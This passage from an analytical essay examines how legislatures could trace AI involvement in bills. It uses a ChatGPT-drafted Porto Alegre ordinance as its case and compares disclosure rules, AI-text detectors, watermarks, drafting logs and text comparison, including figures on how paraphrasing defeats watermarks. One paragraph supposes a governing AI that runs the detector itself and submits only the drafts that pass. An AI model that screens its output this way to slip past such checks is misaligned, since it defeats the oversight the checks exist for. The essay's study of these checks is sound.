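If we count policies instead, ChatGPT contributed 80 percent of the ordinance, because Rosário asked for only one of its five main rules, the ban on charges. A supporter could object that the ban is the whole point of the ordinance, so the AI's share of what matters is small. Finegold's estimate of 70 percent for S.31 is open to the same objection. None of these figures would help a colleague find the waiver.

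The third objection is that a label on everything is worthless. A committee with time to examine only 100 of 1,000 bills closely could read every bill labeled "AI-assisted" if there were 50 of them, but the label wouldn't help it choose if there were 900. Spelling checkers and word processors now use language models, so a broad definition of AI would soon put the label on nearly every bill.

Amendments could make the problem much worse. Silva recalls that on one day in September 2015, Italian opposition senators submitted more than 82 million amendments, which a program had generated by making tiny changes to a basic text. Labeling each amendment accurately would not have helped anyone.

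Asking sponsors to list only the provisions that an AI suggested first, and not its help with spelling or background research, would solve much of this problem. If 900 bills contained such provisions, the committee would at least know which clauses to read. For the water-meter ordinance, it would have had four provisions to read. The list would be harder to compile for a bill that went back and forth between an aide and a chatbot for weeks, and the sponsor might honestly misremember who first suggested what.

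### What voters want

Legislators represent voters, so it matters whether voters object to AI in this work, but the evidence is limited. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, in which nearly half of UK respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants, and a 2026 report from the SOM Institute, a Swedish survey organisation, in which respondents worried that AI-generated misinformation would influence elections.

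Neither finding shows whether voters want labels on bills. A voter who opposes AI assistants would presumably want to know when her representative uses one, but a voter who has no objection may or may not care. "Nearly half" also means that a majority may support the practice or have no opinion. People may well feel differently about an assistant that summarises letters than about one that suggests a tax.

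The UK result suggests that many voters would consider the information relevant. It also helps explain why politicians are reluctant to provide it. If almost half of a member's constituents might disapprove, the harm from a label could outweigh the time she saved by using a chatbot.

### Each rule applied to Porto Alegre

The following table treats each rule as if it had been in force in Porto Alegre in 2023 and everybody had obeyed it.

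| Rule | Would it have applied? | What councillors would have learned before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| New York's CANDOR Act (proposed) | Only if Rosário had given an AI-written speech, for example by reading out ChatGPT's justification | The AI's share of the speech, but nothing about the bill's provisions |
| US House guidance | Yes, and the process would have complied, because human drafters finalised the text | Nothing |
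| IPU guidelines | Yes, as advice | That ChatGPT, version GPT-3.5, had assisted |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Perhaps to the justification when Rosário filed it; probably not after the council's review | Possibly that AI had written the justification |
| "By request" | No, because Rosário wanted the bill himself | Nothing |
| German lobbying record | No, because it covers government bills and human lobbyists | Nothing |
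| Silva's declaration (proposed) | Yes | That AI had written the legal text and the justification, but not necessarily which provisions it had added |

Only the IPU's advice and Silva's proposal, neither of which is binding, would clearly have made the councillors aware that AI had worked on the bill. Even those two would not have drawn their attention to the waiver.

Silva's own study ends with a more informative declaration, which goes through the work task by task. Silva used a tool called Consensus to look for literature, Claude to draw the figures and ChatGPT to make the cover. Silva also explains what happened to the results, for example that every reference Consensus helped to find was then located and read in the original.

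A bill could carry a similar record. For the water-meter ordinance, it might have looked like this on the day of the vote:

- Whose idea: Councillor Ramiro Rosário wanted to ban charges for replacing stolen water meters, after complaints from constituents. His one-sentence prompt is attached.
- Which model: ChatGPT, default version GPT-3.5. His office filed the draft on 7 June 2023 and a new justification on 21 June.
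- What the AI added: the duty to report a theft immediately, the 30-day deadline, the waiver of the water bill if the department misses it, the exception for negligent customers, and the justification.
- What humans changed: the drafting section moved the rules into the 1987 law, protected users of the service instead of property owners, made the department responsible for maintaining the new meter, and deleted its power to issue further rules.
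- Who checked: the drafting section checked the form and the legal office checked whether the council could pass such a law.
- Still open: whether the department's crews can replace a meter within 30 days, and what the waiver will cost if they can't.

Rosário's office could have filled in most of this in 15 minutes, since it had the prompt and the reply. The last entry would probably have been the most useful to the other councillors, who could have called the water department before they voted.

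## Can the origin of a proposal be traced?

A record like the one Rosário's office could have filled in depends on the sponsor's honesty and memory. If she writes "none" in the line about AI, a colleague who doubts her can run a detector on the text, look for any watermark the chatbot left in it, ask for the records of how her office drafted it, or compare it with other documents.

### Judging the wording afterwards

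A detector can be used without anyone's cooperation, even on texts that are years old, but its errors add up over a long text. When Suvanto and colleagues tested their program on single UK paragraphs of known origin, it classified 95 percent correctly but labelled 6.2 percent of the human-written ones as AI. If its mistakes were independent, a statement with ten human-written paragraphs would have about a 47 percent chance of at least one false flag. To avoid this, the researchers ignored paragraphs that scored close to zero.

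Even with that precaution, the program flagged at least one paragraph in 2.35 percent of UK statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In early 2026 it flagged 15.45 percent. We can estimate how many of the later flags are false by assuming that the program catches every statement with AI text in it and still makes mistakes at the 2021 rate. For every 10,000 statements:

1. The program flags 1,545. These are the x statements that really contain AI text, plus 2.35 percent of the other 10,000 − x.
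2. Solving x + 0.0235 × (10,000 − x) = 1,545 gives x ≈ 1,342.
3. The remaining 203 flags are false, which is about 13 percent of 1,545.

The program is accurate enough to show a trend, since an error rate of 2.35 percent can't produce a rise to 15.45 percent. But it is much too inaccurate to justify accusing an individual member, because about one accusation in eight would be wrong. If the 2022 rate of 3.51 percent is a better estimate of its error rate, one in five would be wrong.

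A flag was also weaker evidence of AI use when AI text was rarer. In 2023 the program flagged 4.44 percent of statements, and by the same calculation, more than half of those flags were false. A minister who never used AI and published 30 statements a year would have about an even chance of getting at least one false flag in that time.

Flags on whole texts are more reliable. By the same calculation, only about 6 percent of those from early 2026 should be false. But this estimate relies on a single statement from 2021 that the program flagged by mistake, so the program's real error rate could easily be several times higher. Suvanto and colleagues also cite research suggesting that detectors are biased against second-language and neurodivergent writers, and most parliaments include both.

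False flags would matter less to someone who only wanted to remove AI proposals from a governing AI's menu. Throwing out 2 percent of the human proposals by mistake would do little harm, and nobody would have to be accused. Misses would matter much more. In the earlier example, ten catastrophic AI proposals among 1,000 raised the limit on the risk from 2 to 22 percent. A detector that caught nine of them would still leave the limit at about 4 percent, twice what it was without them. An AI that could run the same detector would submit only the drafts that passed.

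### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that the developer builds into a text as the model writes it. The best-known example is SynthID-Text, which Google added to its Gemini chatbot in 2024 (Google DeepMind, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024). It slightly changes how the model picks each token, which is a word or part of a word.

Normally the model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. SynthID-Text holds a small tournament instead, which *MirrorMark* (2026) describes:

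1. A secret key and the last few tokens, usually four, determine a score for every possible next token. To anyone without the key, these scores look random.
2. The model draws several candidates according to its usual probabilities. It needs two for a tournament of one round, four for two rounds, and so on.
3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher score goes through. Each round uses a new set of scores.
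4. The winner becomes the next token in the text.

Anyone with the key can later recompute a text's scores and average them. In the simplest version, every score is 0 or 1. A human writer doesn't know the scores, so her text averages about 0.5, while a watermarked text averages higher.

How far the average score rises above 0.5 depends on how freely the model could choose. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives the chance that a token scores 1 after one round as 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two draws from the model produce the same token. If two words are equally likely, C is 1/2 and the average is 0.625. If only one word is possible, C is 1, the average stays at 0.5, and there is no watermark. This is a problem for legislation because exact citations and standard enacting formulas leave the model almost no choice, though a bill's justification leaves it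 a great deal.

The detector also needs enough text. The same paper gives a cautious rule that keeps false alarms below 1 percent. To be flagged under this rule, a text of 200 tokens must average more than 0.607, and a text of 1,000 tokens more than 0.548. An average of 0.625 exceeds both thresholds.

Suppose an editor replaces one token in ten at random. A score survives only if its own token and the four before it are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. The average falls to about 0.574, which is too low for 200 tokens but still enough for 1,000. If the editor replaces one token in five, only 33 percent of the scores survive and the average drops to 0.541, which is just too low even for 1,000 tokens. Real tournaments have several rounds and so leave more evidence per word, but editing reduces that evidence in the same way.

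### How well watermarks survive editing

Delbianco and colleagues report that Google's own trial of watermarking covered about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant loss of quality in users' feedback. That result counters the objection that watermarks make text worse, but the trial didn't involve legislators' offices rewriting the responses.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, tested ten watermarks against a range of edits. They set each detector to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts by mistake. For SynthID-Text, on summaries of academic papers, they found:

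| What happened to the marked text | Share still detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% |
| Synonyms for some words | 91.9% |
| Lighter paraphrase by a language model | 65.4% |
| Heavier paraphrase | 49.8% |
| Typing errors added | 32.1% |
| Translation into French and back | 23.2% |
| Inserted into a human text, as a quarter of the whole | 82.9% |
| Inserted into a human text, as a tenth of the whole | 3.9% |

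The pattern is in the choice of words, so retyping a chatbot's text exactly doesn't remove it, though careless retyping might. The last row matters most for legislation, because a chatbot's clause in a bill that humans otherwise wrote closely resembles a marked passage that makes up a tenth of the text. The detector missed almost all of those passages.

More recently, Tamim and Khan (2026) got worse results in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, when they tested whether watermarks could serve as evidence in court. Their SynthID detector missed 24 of 30 marked texts that nobody had edited. It recognised only one of 59 paraphrases of texts it had previously recognised, and it flagged 5.4 percent of paraphrased human texts. The sample was small, and they used an open-source version with its own settings, so these figures don't apply to Google's system. The gap between 99.8 and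 20 percent for unedited text mostly shows how much detection depends on the settings, the model and the kind of text.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question for Gemini itself, because Google's detector has given them only a yes or no, not the underlying score, according to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025).

Newer watermarks only partly survive paraphrasing. It cut the detection rate of the watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) to 34.9 percent on one model and 57.0 percent on another. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested three kinds of watermark and reports that, after three rounds of paraphrasing, a marked text still outscored an unmarked one between 80 and 87 percent of the time. That is far better than chance but, like the parliamentary detector's results, too weak to justify accusing anybody. Delbianco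 and colleagues also summarise a theoretical limit, which is that no watermark can withstand an opponent who can keep making small changes and checking that the text is still good.

Most legislators' offices aren't trying to remove watermarks, but ordinary drafting removes much of them anyway. If ChatGPT had watermarked its reply to Rosário, a detector would probably have found the watermark in the justification, which has no legal force and which the drafting section hardly changed. It would probably have missed the watermark in the rewritten articles, which contain the waiver.

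### What watermarks require from developers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to make AI-generated text detectable by machine, as far as technically feasible. Systems on the market before that date have until 2 December to comply. Delbianco and colleagues explain that companies that sign a voluntary code of practice are expected to watermark texts longer than 200 tokens. As a result, much more of the text that reaches parliaments may soon carry a watermark.

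A parliament would still depend on the developers to read a watermark. Each detector looks for one company's watermark, so a clerk who suspected that a bill was drafted with AI would have to try several. The code also lets companies restrict access to their text detectors, mainly to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results can mislead. A parliamentary drafting office ought to qualify, but a voter or a local reporter might not.

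A positive result from a company's watermark detector is fairly strong evidence that some of the wording came from that company's model. It doesn't show who submitted the text or whether anyone studied it afterwards. A negative result shows very little, because a person may have written the text, it may have come from another company's model or one that adds no watermark, or an editor may have removed the watermark by changing the wording.

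Signed content records are more exact. The developer attaches a statement to a file, for example that a certain model generated it on a certain day, and signs it with a cryptographic key. Anyone can then check that the statement is genuine and that nobody has altered the file. This can work well for photographs, but text loses the statement when somebody copies the words into another document, as Rosário's office did when it filed ChatGPT's reply. Delbianco and colleagues note that this is why the code doesn't rely on such records for free-form text.

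A legislature could avoid the problem by running its own drafting system and storing a signed copy of every reply before anyone edited it, which would give it most of a drafting log.

### Drafting logs

A drafting log contains the instructions an office gave a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, and each later version of the text. The published file on the water-meter ordinance is a nearly complete log.

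Chatbots already keep much of this record, and journalists have started to ask for it. In January 2025 somebody requested the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, under the Freedom of Information Act. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, refused. According to its *Response* (2025), the Act covered only his official conversations, and separating them from the personal ones would cost more than the limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. The department suggested asking only for a plain-text copy of the official conversations. It released them on 11 March with its second *Response* (2025).

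*Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) reports that New Scientist had obtained Kyle's ChatGPT records and believed this was the world's first test of whether freedom of information laws cover chatbots. The outcome was not obvious, because ministers' search histories had stayed private on the grounds that a search produces no new information (The New World, *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*). A chatbot's reply, however, is a new document. Irish lawyers have since concluded that their own law could also cover officials' chatbot use (Law Society of Ireland, *FOI act could cover use of AI tools*, 2025).

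Most of Kyle's questions were harmless, such as which podcasts to appear on and how to explain antimatter. But he also asked why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons, then added a list of possible solutions he hadn't asked for, including government grants and training programmes. None of the other methods could have found this exchange, because its text need not appear in any bill or speech.

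The log still doesn't show that ChatGPT influenced Kyle. If he had announced a training programme a month later, the idea might have come from that list or from any of the business groups that have wanted one for years. A log can show when someone received a suggestion, but that person may already have thought of it.

The largest release of chat logs so far comes from Washington State. Sanford obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations for *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) through public-records requests to nearly a dozen cities. Everett and Bellingham responded fastest. Reporters could then compare the logs with published documents sentence by sentence. About half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe, fully or partly matched ChatGPT's draft. ChatGPT wrote all of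 a letter from Everett's mayor urging a member of Congress to co-sponsor a bill on police drones, based on a three-sentence prompt.

Some of the conversations were about policy. One Everett employee uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider. Another used ChatGPT to help with the housing section of the city's long-term development plan, and the city council later approved updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's output. In *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up*, Sanford (2025) found that seven of the ten guiding principles in Bellingham's draft AI policy seem to be partly copied from ChatGPT.

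Logs can also reveal motives. Sanford later reported on a Bellingham employee who had allegedly used ChatGPT to favour a particular vendor for a city contract, and the city opened an investigation, according to Cascade PBS.

They can also show that people did not simply accept what ChatGPT wrote. When ChatGPT described 29 public comments on the development plan as expressing worry about rapid growth, the employee reread them, found that they mostly supported more housing, and corrected it. A speech that ChatGPT drafted for Everett's mayor was only vaguely similar to the one she gave. A detector could not have shown the employee's correction or how much the mayor's speech differed from the draft.

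### Gaps in the logs, and reasons to keep them closed

The Washington requests produced no conversations from any elected official. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used both ChatGPT and Claude in her job, and Sanford asked her why her conversations were missing. She said that she hadn't been logged in, so nothing was saved, and that the work was "transitory". She says she now logs in. Her explanation may well be true, but an official with something to hide could give the same one.

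An incomplete log can be worse than none. A member could ask a chatbot for ideas on her own phone, choose one, and type it into her official account as an instruction. The official log would open with a clear, specific request in her own words and look just like Rosário's.

The privacy objection is also serious, and much of it concerns people other than the officials. Bre Garcia, a Bellingham resident, emailed the city about unploughed snow. She later learned from reporters that an employee had pasted her email into ChatGPT and sent her its reply with only four words added. City staff had to redact other logs that contained details of an open police case or computer code for tracking homeless camps. Sanford found that many records contained sensitive personal information that the law did not allow the cities to black out.

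Legislators have a further objection to making their logs public. Many legislatures have some form of legislative privilege, which protects members' deliberations from outside demands, and the US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress. This protection is useful because a member ought to be able to ask for the strongest arguments against her own bill without handing them to her opponents. If her log were public, she might stop asking, which would make the bill worse. She might also switch to her personal phone, which would leave the log incomplete.

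But the objection is to publishing everything, and tracing a bill requires publishing much less. The narrower request for Kyle's records avoided the cost problem by leaving out his private conversations. A legislature could similarly limit disclosure to the exchanges that produced a provision in the filed text. Its own clerk could hold the rest under seal and open a few logs at random, which would give members some reason to keep them honestly.

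Eight weeks passed between the first request for Kyle's history and its release. Many bills would have come to a vote by then, so a log is most useful to colleagues if the sponsor files it with the bill.

### Comparing texts

Text comparison is the oldest of these methods and has exposed the most copying. A program cuts two documents into short overlapping runs of words and counts the runs they share. "The department may not charge the owner for replacing a stolen water meter" contains nine runs of five words. If another city's law has the same nine, one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third. The dates usually show which came first.

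In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million US bills with model bills. They found that legislators had copied more than 10,000 bills almost entirely from the models over eight years, and that more than 2,100 of those had become law. LobbyPlag, a website that activists and journalists started in 2013, showed amendments to the EU's data-protection law next to papers from companies and trade associations, so readers could see which members of the European Parliament had submitted a lobbyist's wording as their own.

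Comparing the text of bills can still help trace their origins. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,804 American bills about AI and automated decisions. The study found that a civil-rights group's model bill, already known as the basis for the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, shared substantial language with 11 other bills. Reporters had linked six state bills to another model bill, which the software company Workday reportedly promoted, and the researchers found a seventh in Oklahoma.

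These results depend on having the original text. A shared passage is strong evidence because two people rarely write the same long sentence by chance. Anyone can check the match by reading both texts. It also points to a source that people can question, which a detector's score does not.

A bill drafted by a chatbot usually has no original to find, because the chatbot composes a new text for each request. If a hundred members ask for a bill on stolen water meters, they will get a hundred different wordings, and perhaps none will match anything on file. The conversation that produced a bill could serve as the original, but only if the investigator already has the log.

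Chatbots also make it easier to hide human borrowing. In the sentence about water meters, changing "charge" to "bill" breaks five of the nine runs, and changing "replacing" to "renewing" breaks the other four. Real programs compare whole documents and can tolerate a few changes, so a light edit won't hide a copied bill. But a lobbyist can now have a chatbot quickly rewrite the whole model bill for every state.

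The Everett case shows how easily one person can now produce many differently worded letters. An employee had ChatGPT write more than 20 individualised letters supporting an application for $7 million in housing money, for local organisations and politicians to sign. The application included 23 distinct letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's drafts. The federal department that received them may have thought they were the work of 23 supporters. Sanford could identify their source because he had the log.

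Comparing meaning instead of wording would get around some of this. A program could list each bill's provisions and look for the same combination, such as a duty to report, a 30-day deadline and a waiver. But bills on the same subject resemble each other anyway, and many laws written by people have 30-day deadlines.

An investigator could also give the same chatbot a similar prompt a hundred times. If the waiver appeared in 80 of the replies but in hardly any water-meter laws written by people, that would suggest, but not prove, that it came from the chatbot. The investigator would need the version of the model used for the draft, which the company may have withdrawn.

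### Ideas that leave no record

Detectors, watermarks and text comparison all trace wording, so they are useful when an office pastes in a chatbot's draft but nearly useless when it takes only the idea. Drafting logs can also trace an idea, but only if the conversation took place on an account whose records somebody kept.

Suppose a member asks a chatbot on her own phone what other cities do about empty shops, and it suggests a levy that doubles every year. She likes the idea and explains it to her aide the next morning. He writes two pages from his notes, and the legislature's lawyers turn those into a bill. An AI detector classifies the bill as human-written, because humans wrote all of it. The text has no watermark and matches no earlier bill. The office's log begins with the aide's notes, which accurately record that the levy was the member's idea. She could tell a committee where she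 got the idea if anyone asked and she still remembered.
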